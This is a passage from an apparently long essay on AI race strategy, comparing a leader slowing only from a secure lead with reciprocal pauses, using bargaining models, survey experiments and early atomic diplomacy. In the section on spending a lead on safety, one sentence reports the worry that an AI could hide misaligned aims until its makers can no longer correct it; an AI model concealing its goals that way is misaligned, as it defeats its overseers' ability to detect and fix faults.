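
which is the growth they give up by pacing. Suppose profits would grow by about 30% a year in a race and safety research advances at a third of full speed. Pacing then costs 20 percentage points of growth a year, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries roughly a one-in-five risk of disaster each year.

That threshold is high partly because these companies care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria. At lower levels, the companies can't sustain permanent joint pacing, and at higher levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as capability research.

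In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, even though a capability earns no profit and creates no risk until a company deploys it. Greater transparency about companies' internal AI models therefore helps for the same reason that faster detection helps in Gan's game.

The results might also apply to competition between America and China, according to a footnote in the paper. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a leader can pause until its rival catches up would be harder to accept for a government that feared conquest than for a company that feared lower profits.

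### Spending a lead on safety

How much a pause achieves depends on what safety researchers can do in the time available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the political will they need and the time they provide. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses up its own lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

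Plan C is the closest to slowing only from a secure lead. The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* extends it to an American government that would regulate as strictly as it could without losing to China, and would not sabotage Chinese projects. In that version the lead is between 1 and 12 months, which isn't enough to ensure a high degree of safety.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that safety work would probably take more than a year. If so, even the full 12 months in Gan's example would be too short. He said developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. An AI clever enough to know that its aims differed from its makers' might also hide this until they could no longer correct it, so developers can't rely on finding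 and fixing each fault.

The AI Futures Project believes that America can gain at most a year or so by slowing alone, but that international agreements could provide years and perhaps decades. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, American and Chinese restraint under such an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. Each would audit the other's data centres, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* claims that America could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection.

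America wouldn't keep its lead under Plan A. Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, and other countries would be allowed to catch up, because the plan treats a monopoly on advanced AI as a danger in itself. A leader that adopted Plan A would give up the advantage that the lead condition requires it to secure before slowing.

The scenario's pause at the level of top human experts lasts five years, far beyond month 18.9. Kokotajlo shares Gan's worry about growing computing power. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the two sides might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. He says they should then destroy the data centres built since the deal. That would remove much of the advantage of cheating late, provided each side believed the other could and would do it.

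Inspecting large data centres may not be enough to enforce a mutual pause. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If these replies are wrong, a mutual pause could fail even if neither government built a large secret programme.

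The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. America would rely on its existing lead while it waited for China's answer, and in Gan's example it could wait at most 12 months.

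## Whether a leader's promise can be believed

In the models above, the worst outcome for a follower, short of catastrophe, is coming second. A real follower must also consider what the winner would do to it afterwards. The leader can promise not to harm it, but the follower can't be sure the leader will keep that promise after winning. This is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between two states that understand each other perfectly.

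### How a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and no court can hold it to its earlier promises. Its declining rival may therefore attack while the odds of winning are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining state may do this even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the other state had grown stronger.

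Powell (2006) turned this into a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. War follows if the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the war would destroy. The example below applies the condition to invented numbers.

A leader and a follower divide benefits worth 100 a year. Both value benefits 10% less for each year they have to wait, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 today. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of it and leave the winner with 900. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but both sides know that chance will drop to 20% next year and stay there.

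1. If the follower attacks now, each side can expect half of 900, or 450.
2. An equal division that lasted forever would give each side 500, so both would prefer it to war.
3. Next year, however, the leader could expect 80% of 900, or 720, from a war, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the follower at most 280, which is worth 252 today.
4. The leader can sweeten the deal by giving the follower all 100 of this year's benefits. The follower's best peaceful outcome is then worth 352.
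5. Since 352 is less than 450, the follower attacks.

The leader may sincerely want the equal division today, but the follower knows the leader will be able to get more next year. This problem arises without either side lying or miscalculating.

The size and speed of the shift both matter. If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 35%, its best peaceful outcome would be worth about 474, which is enough to keep the peace. Peace would also hold if its chance fell to 20% in equal steps over three years, because the leader could give the follower everything in those years and still come out ahead. This suggests that an AI lead that widens gradually is less dangerous than one that opens suddenly. A leader that rushes to reach its threshold, so that it can slow down before its systems become too dangerous, would be taking the riskier route.

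A rising state can also gain by limiting its own rise. In the example, a leader that stopped when the follower still had a 35% chance would be sure of at least 527, compared with 450 from the war it would otherwise provoke. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, which weakened the others' motive for a preventive war.

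Fearon's historical cases are more qualified than his theory. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it wouldn't. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns didn't trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

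The commitment problem is harder to solve under the lead condition, which asks the follower to let the balance of power move against it first and trust the leader afterwards. Inspectors can't verify what a government will want in three years. A reciprocal pause, if it holds, keeps the balance roughly where it is, so each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing now, and monitoring can help with that.

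### Whether strength calms a rival or alarms it

In Fearon's model, states know each other's motives. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined what happens when they don't, contrasting two models that give opposite advice. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness, so strength and firmness restrain it, while early concessions encourage it to ask for more. In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe, so a build-up sets off a security dilemma in which each side's response seems to confirm the other's fears.

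A leader that widens its lead before offering restraint is relying on the deterrence model. If that model fits the follower, an offer made from a narrow lead may look like weakness, so waiting makes sense. If the spiral model fits, the follower will have built up its own programme in the meantime and will distrust the offer. The choice depends on what the follower wants, which the leader can't observe. Jervis added in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Many AI capabilities, including the ability to find security flaws in computer networks, can't be identified as offensive or defensive.

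If mistrust comes only from uncertainty about motives, a state with good intentions has to find a way to show them. Andrew Kydd, whose work on reassurance includes *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), argues that it can do this through costly signals, which are gestures big enough that a state planning to exploit its rival wouldn't make them. They must also be small enough that a well-meaning state can survive being wrong about the other side. Kydd interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's arms concessions at the end of the Cold War as signals of this kind.

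A state that is two years ahead can make a much bigger concession than one that is two months ahead, which is an argument for getting ahead first. But the follower learns less from a concession that the leader can make easily. An aggressive leader might give up one month out of 24 just for the publicity.

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a history of the settlements that followed major wars, offers a more hopeful precedent for the lead condition. Ikenberry argues that a dominant state can make its power acceptable by binding itself through institutions. It gives up some freedom of action and lets weaker states have a say, and in return they accept an order that may still serve the leader's interests after its superiority has faded. The United States did this with Western Europe and Japan after 1945, when it was far ahead of everyone else. But those countries were allies or under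 occupation, and they wanted American protection from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, whose position most resembled China's today, stayed outside the American-led order.

### Promising not to use what one has built

A leader can promise to build a dangerous capability slowly or not at all, and it can separately promise never to use it to destroy a rival's independence. A government could build the capability slowly and still use it that way, or race to build it and then threaten nobody. Patell and Guest (2026) study the second promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Their aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

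Two problems recur in their analysis. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial to a much more powerful United States later. If AI makes the economy many times larger, forfeiting a hundred billion dollars might hardly matter. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because those already in office are tempted by power that nobody has had before. A leading country that needs several years to reach its threshold may well have a different president by then.

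In the paper's formula for the type-shift problem, the follower will refrain from attacking only if the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive is at most *c*/*V*, where *c* is what the follower would lose in a preventive war and *V* is what it would lose to an aggressive leader. If those losses are 20 and 100, the follower will tolerate a risk of up to 20%. Even a completely honest leader could therefore provoke an attack if the follower thought there was a 25% chance of a more aggressive successor.

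Patell and Guest then describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it make restraint credible in their model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty at least matches the gain from domination |
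| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit at least matches the gain from domination |

(The base is an example of showing resolve to defend an ally, which is what these signals were first used to explain.)

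A follower learns nothing about a leader's intentions from sunk costs, because an aggressive leader will accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from domination. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because it also wants to survive long enough to dominate.

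A leader that slows down while keeping a secure lead gives up revenue and perhaps some surplus months, but it keeps the power that worries the follower. An aggressive leader would therefore be happy to slow down too. It would be much less willing to let its lead shrink below the secure level, because it would lose some of its ability to dominate. But under the lead condition, the leader would speed up again at that point.

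In principle, leaders can make a promise believable by tying their hands, which means ensuring they would be penalized for breaking it, but the penalty has to be enormous. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits, though experiments suggest that reputation can make some assurances more credible. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would do some harm to the state's reputation, but probably not enough to make the promise believable on its own.

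Reducible costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. No one would have to decide when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips all along. But it would still be necessary to decide how many chips are enough, and to stop a much stronger United States from taking them back by force. The host might have to destroy them at the first sign of an attack.

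### Removing the option to attack

The strongest assurance would make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American AI systems could lack the capabilities needed to overpower another state, or could refuse to use them even when ordered to. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof both that known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make discoveries that people then turned into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the restriction, unless each generation passed the restriction on to the next. Locking in the restriction this way would make later mistakes harder to correct, and the same method could be abused to lock in something worse.

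Other guarantees would apply to the weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, so it can't carry out a first strike. But its owner would have a reason to trick it into detecting an attack, and an enemy would have a reason to trick it into missing one. A simpler version could switch itself off if it entered the rival's airspace. Either kind would reassure a rival only if such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal. Automatic degradation would instead disable key American assets if the United States struck first. Its nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

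Patell and Guest call the deposits, shields and automatic penalties speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Their more practical measures include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. None of these would be convincing alone, and some could backfire, because a new rule about AI-derived weapons might persuade a rival that such weapons were close.

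How much reassurance a follower needs depends on what it already believes. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample its rivals, Patell and Guest think credible restraint is very difficult, and possible only with a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They think real adversaries are less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it that way. If it gives each of these three claims a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it puts its risk of being trampled at 12.5%. The follower in the earlier example would tolerate 20%, so modest measures might be enough to keep the risk below that level. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until then.

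This argument is reasonable, but it makes the lead condition harder to defend. A leader that visibly widens its lead removes one, and perhaps two, of the follower's doubts. If the same follower becomes certain that a decisive advantage is possible and that the leader will get it, the risk it sees rises from one in eight to one in two, even if its opinion of the leader's intentions hasn't changed. The follower also becomes less confident that it will catch up. A leader can therefore reassure a follower most easily when its lead is small, but a leader following the lead condition won't have promised to slow down by then.

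### Whether a follower would attack while the lead is growing

In Fearon's and Powell's models, a follower has the most reason to act while the leader is still pulling ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to build a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war.

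*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, treats such resistance as the basis for stability. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. The three call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a state probably can't meet the lead condition, because its rivals will interfere before its lead is secure. Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and that physical attacks would mean striking a nuclear power.

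Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, were much less worried about preventive war in *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025). Patell and Guest place the two works at opposite ends of the range of opinion. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on another RAND paper by Burdette, give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to prevent it. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post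 on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state approaching superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant. There is no known case of a state nearing superintelligence against which to test these judgements.

In the earlier numerical example, the follower would wait if war destroyed a fifth of the benefits instead of a tenth, since attacking would be worth 400 and waiting 424. If war destroyed half, as a nuclear war easily might, no fall in the follower's chances could make an attack worthwhile. That supports Burdette, but it assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as one today. A decisive strategic advantage would let the leader win with almost no losses, so it would have no reason to leave the follower anything. Waiting would then be worth only this year's 100, compared with 250 from attacking now. So the likelihood of war depends heavily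 on whether the follower believes that AI could make its nuclear deterrent useless. The belief that superintelligence would decide everything is a reason to want a large lead, but it also gives a rival who shares it a strong motive to attack. People who think such an advantage is impossible can worry less about preventive war, but they also have less reason to insist on a large lead.

A follower that would never start a war over a data centre might still sabotage the leader by stealing its models or corrupting a training run, particularly if it could deny responsibility. That could shrink the leader's lead and provoke retaliation, even if both governments wanted to avoid a war.

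Defenders of a large lead can reply, as in the deterrence model, that a clear lead discourages any challenge. If everyone can see who would win, the weaker side has no reason to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey's theory that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength gives this argument some support, and Powell's condition partly supports it too. In the original example, where war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a follower with less than about a 21% chance of winning would never attack, even if its chance was about to fall to zero, because it would have so little left to protect. A leader that far ahead has passed the dangerous period. But Fearon points out that Blainey's theory is misleading in cases of preventive war, where the declining state attacks partly because both sides agree about how power is shifting. For the argument to hold, the follower also has to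 be militarily weak, not just behind in AI. China could be two years behind in AI and still have enough nuclear weapons to do unbearable damage to the United States, even if the United States won the war.

The leader may also be wrong about how clear its lead is. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and they refused repeated offers of compromise because they didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately, which it did. The Japanese knew more about Russian weaknesses and about how good their own army was, but they couldn't prove this to the Russians without giving away their plans. AI capability is harder to measure than the size of an army or navy, so a government that believes its lead is large enough to deter an attack could make the same mistake.

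## Experiments on concessions and assurances from the stronger side

Experiments can isolate the effect of one side's strength better than historical cases can. An experimenter can make one player stronger, keep everything else the same, and see how the other responds, while historians can't rerun 1904 with a weaker Russia to see whether Japan would still have attacked. However, the players are usually students or survey respondents, which limits what the experiments can show about governments.

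### Small concessions that don't require a lead

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would announce a small concession, make it on the promised date whether or not its rival had agreed to anything, and invite a concession in return. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession would be larger. If the rival tried to take advantage, the first side would resist and then try again. The strategy is known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

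GRIT doesn't exactly fit either condition. The reciprocal condition fails if each side waits for the other to act. Osgood's answer is that one side should go first, with steps so small that it would lose little if the other cheated. That side would feel safe because it would still have enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, so a state slightly behind could use GRIT as well as one with a long lead.

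Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested parts of this strategy in the 1970s and 1980s. They often used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Lindskold's 1978 review of the laboratory research was broadly favourable to Osgood. Some of the experiments gave one player more power, but that advantage was fixed, whereas a follower facing a leader with a twelve-month threshold has to decide whether to accept a gap that will widen before the leader slows down.

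### Accepting an offer before power shifts

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model of preventive war in the laboratory. Two players, A and B, share a resource worth 1 in each round. A proposes a division and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, both lose 0.2 and a lottery, which stands for war, gives one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30% in the first round and 70% from the second round on.

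After each round, the computer randomly continues or ends the game. Tingley set the probability of another round at 30% for half of the students and 70% for the other half. In a prisoner's dilemma, players who are likely to meet again tend to cooperate more, though in some experiments the difference is small. In Tingley's game, a longer future should reduce cooperation, because B will spend more of the game in a weak position.

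With a 70% chance of another round, the game lasts 3.33 rounds on average. If B chooses war in the first round, it can expect 70% of 3.33, minus the 0.2 it loses by fighting, or 2.13. If B waits, A can offer it the whole resource in the first round but needs to offer only 0.24 a round after that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.56 to B, so B should reject even an offer of the whole resource. With a 30% chance of another round, B should accept any first offer of at least about 0.73.

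Seventy-two students played, 36 in each treatment, and earned an average of $24 in the longer games and $17 in the shorter ones. Each student played everyone else in the session once, then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

| Offers and stage | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
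| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

Once the students knew the game, they rejected generous offers much more often when the future was long. The evidence for a difference across all offers is weaker (p = 0.08, one-sided test), partly because players in both treatments nearly always rejected offers below half.

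The theory predicts that if A makes the right offers, B will reject all of them in the long games and none in the short games. The students' rejection rates were far from both predictions. Almost 40% of the generous offers in the long games still led to peace, although war offered a higher payoff. Some of the rejections in the short games were sensible, since an offer of exactly 0.7 is just below what B should accept. But A also offered too little on average, and many games ended in a war that a better offer would have prevented. Tingley found some signs that understanding the game brought behaviour closer to the theory's predictions. Students in a game theory class were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer after a lecture on repeated games, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

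The experiment gives reason for concern specifically about slowing only from a secure lead. A reciprocal pause that keeps the balance steady is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a long future gives both sides a reason to cooperate. If the leader plans to extend its lead before slowing, a long future instead gives the follower more to lose by waiting. Two governments that expect to be rivals for decades might therefore find a reciprocal pause easier to arrange, but a slowdown that depends on one side's lead harder.

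Power shifted by the same amount in every game, however, so Tingley could show that a longer future makes such a shift more dangerous but couldn't measure how many rejections the shift itself caused. A treatment in which A stayed at 30% would have measured this. A also couldn't make promises about later rounds, so the game didn't test the kind of promise a leader would make to slow down. Tingley suggested testing whether talk or institutions would help.

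### Believing a stronger rival

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked people directly about assurances, which are promises not to punish a target that complies. A threat needs an assurance because the target has no reason to give in if it expects punishment anyway. They argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, since a state that can easily win a fight can always make further demands.

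In a March 2018 experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read a story set in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Experts in the story take this to mean provocations against American forces nearby.

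The researchers varied two facts at random. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. They also read that China had divided the Paracel Islands with Vietnam in 2020. Some were told that China had respected the deal since then, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows how much each fact changed the average answer. Respondents answered the two belief questions on a scale from 0 to 4, and willingness to resist had four levels.

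| What respondents learned about China | Belief in its assurance | Belief in its threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is militarily superior | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| It kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No clear effect | −0.29 |

Power weakened the assurance, but a record of restraint strengthened it by more. Respondents found a superior China that had kept its earlier deal slightly more believable, by about 0.14 points, than a weaker China that had broken one. This suggests a leader can make up for the distrust its power causes if it has behaved well before. But the record helped a strong China about as much as a weak one, so it added to trust without removing the effect of power. The record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

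These effects are modest. Each fact accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how far people believed the assurance.

A supporter of the lead condition could cite the last column, which shows that Americans trusted a stronger China less but were also less willing to resist it, because its power strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. If the aim is to make a rival give way, a lead may work even if the rival never believes the leader's promises. Cebul and colleagues caution that this balance could easily change. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for extra power to strengthen the threat. If the threat had been convincing from the start, extra power might have done little except weaken the assurance.

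The AI race may be closer to that second case. An American threat to keep developing AI unless China slows is already believable, because American companies are developing it now. A longer lead would make that threat only a little more believable, and would give Beijing more reason to doubt that America would stop if China slowed. This is an inference from an experiment about islands, though. A longer lead might also make China think competing was hopeless.

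A record of restraint is harder to establish in practice than in a survey. Respondents read one sentence about a deal that China had kept for five years, but real governments can look at more than one episode. Cebul and colleagues describe how Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. The United States intervened militarily against his government in 2011, arguably breaching those assurances. A rival could reasonably question whether the leading side's promise to slow down would last even eight years.

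Lawler (1992) was more pessimistic, arguing from bargaining research that people use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones when power is unequal. This doesn't contradict the survey, because someone can give in to a stronger opponent on one demand and still be more hostile over the whole relationship. Respondents in the survey made a single choice about distant islands, whereas a follower in an AI race would have years to steal models, build chips or look for allies after agreeing to slow down.

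The studies also differ in whether the balance of power was shifting. Tingley's players knew that the balance was about to turn against them, and they often chose to fight while they still had the advantage. In the survey, the stronger country was already stronger, so respondents couldn't gain anything by acting before a shift. Both results could be true if a rival is most likely to resist while the lead is growing and more likely to give way once it is established. That pattern is consistent with Powell's theory, but neither experiment followed the same people from one stage to the other.

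### Seeing the rival's point of view

A government that understood how its lead looked to its rival might choose a less alarming policy. In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people in both countries were prone to the biases behind the security dilemma, and whether considering the other side's perspective would reduce those biases.

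Taking the other side's perspective could make people more hostile or less, depending on what they already believed. Someone who thinks China is building AI out of fear may become more sympathetic after imagining China's point of view, while someone who thinks China wants to dominate Asia may only imagine that ambition more vividly. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American and Chinese judgement, Abbe (2026) also warns of the risks of using empathy and perspective taking to correct misperceptions.

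An offer to slow if a rival slows works best if each side can see that the other might be slowing because it fears the technology. A leader that will slow only from a secure lead has to guess how much of an advantage its rival will tolerate. If the leader's officials already regard the rival as an aggressor, asking them to consider the rival's perspective may not improve that guess.

Feeling powerful may also make a state feel less safe. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that a sense of power increases the threats people perceive. In an experiment with Americans, rising power led to greater perceived threat than declining power did. Among Russian elites, a sense of their country's power predicted perceived threat more consistently than the competing explanations did. The paper finds the same relationship between power and perceived threat in American foreign-policy documents from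 the Cold War.

If a leader sees more threats as it pulls ahead, it could keep deciding that its lead isn't quite secure. The formal models don't capture this problem with the lead condition, because in them a lead makes its holder safer and therefore readier to pause. The documents are weaker evidence than the experiment that power makes people see more threats, since powerful states have interests in more places and may really face more threats. And people who report more threat in a survey might still choose to slow down.

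### From students and survey respondents to governments

The students in Tingley's experiment risked a few dollars, and war in the game cost only 0.2, or 6% of what the whole resource was worth over an average long game. By the same formulas, if war had cost more than about 1.33, or 40% of that total, A could have offered enough to prevent it even with the same shift in power. The losses from a war between nuclear powers would probably be far above that share, so the rejection rates are very weak evidence of how likely China would be to attack an American data centre. They are better evidence about resistance that would harm China less, such as sabotage or refusing to sign an agreement.

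Experiments can show the direction of an effect more convincingly. Tingley sees no clear reason for experienced decision makers to respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, and argues that they might behave more as the theory predicts from the start. Cebul and colleagues make a similar argument about their respondents. Research suggests that political elites think further ahead than the public, so they should pay more attention to what a rival might demand next. When Cebul and colleagues looked only at the respondents who most resembled policymakers, the results were much the same. However, those respondents were still answering a questionnaire, without intelligence reports to read or the risk of being blamed for a mistake.

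Governments also make these decisions in groups. In another experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. They studied signals of resolve, and signals of restraint may work differently. But if groups are slow to revise any first impression, a survey of individuals will exaggerate how quickly a gesture could change a government's view. An early concession would then have an advantage over a bigger one made after years of racing, when the rival's officials have already made up their minds.

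None of these experiments had people choose between the reciprocal condition and the lead condition, and a poll about AI could easily fail to distinguish them. An American who says the country should slow down "if it is safe to do so" might mean that China has to slow too, or that America has to be two years ahead. A survey would have to vary the size of the American lead and China's behaviour independently to tell these views apart. People who favoured the reciprocal condition would support slowing once China slowed, even if the lead were small, while those who favoured the lead condition would support it once the lead was large, even if China kept racing. A matching survey in China would need to measure whether respondents believed each American promise, and whether they would want their own government to slow down in return.

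## Restraint offered from nuclear superiority, 1945–1953

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Soviet leaders had to deal with a much stronger rival, a situation survey respondents can only imagine. American officials suggested several forms of restraint in those years, and again before they tested a hydrogen bomb.

### Stimson changes his mind

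Secretary of War Henry Stimson at first wanted to use the American lead as leverage. In a paper he gave President Harry Truman in July 1945, he advised going slowly on any atomic partnership with the Soviet Union until it put a new constitution into practice. He hoped America's head start could help bring about that change.

By September 1945, Stimson thought this would backfire. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he warned that Moscow would resent any demand for internal change. He expected the Soviets to have a bomb in four to twenty years, and thought the date mattered less than whether they were willing partners by then. He argued that if Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own. Jervis later called this logic the spiral model.

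Stimson wanted Washington to tell Moscow directly that the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that nobody would use one without the others' consent. This is the reciprocal condition, but the Soviet Union would have abandoned a programme that had yet to produce a bomb, while the United States would have kept its factories, its knowledge and the impounded bombs.

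Stimson didn't mention inspection, and he admitted that he might be gambling on Soviet good faith. He thought that if he was wrong, the Soviet Union might get its bomb a little sooner. A leader several years ahead can take that risk, so his memorandum also supports making a reciprocal offer while the lead is long. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, expected the lead to last no more than three or four years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

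The cabinet discussed Stimson's idea on 21 September. Patterson supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred to see what the monopoly could achieve in negotiations. A history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, presents Stimson and Byrnes as the opposite sides of a divided policy. Truman never made the direct approach Stimson had proposed. In November he joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in proposing a United Nations commission, although Stimson had warned that Moscow wouldn't take a proposal from a large group of countries seriously.

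Around the same time, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested a smaller step that didn't depend on the Soviet response. The United States would put its bomb material into a form that took time to prepare for use in weapons, so that other countries had less reason to fear a sudden attack. This resembles the small first concessions that Osgood later recommended, but it required too little sacrifice to show that the United States was sincere.

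### Controls first, American disarmament last

The first detailed American plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and the public administrator David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report proposed an international authority that would own the technology and develop its peaceful uses, rather than a ban on nuclear weapons.

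Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN commission. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the international authority but added severe penalties for violators, and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The steps would come in roughly this order:

1. Governments agree on a charter that creates the authority and fixes the later stages.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
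3. It takes over all dangerous plants, inspects other nuclear activity and gains free access for its staff, while penalties for violations come into force.
4. When the whole system works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

Baruch argued that simple promises to renounce weapons had failed before. He also wanted violators punished immediately, partly because the plan itself could help a follower catch up much faster. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but it might need only 12 months if its government seized one of the authority's plants.

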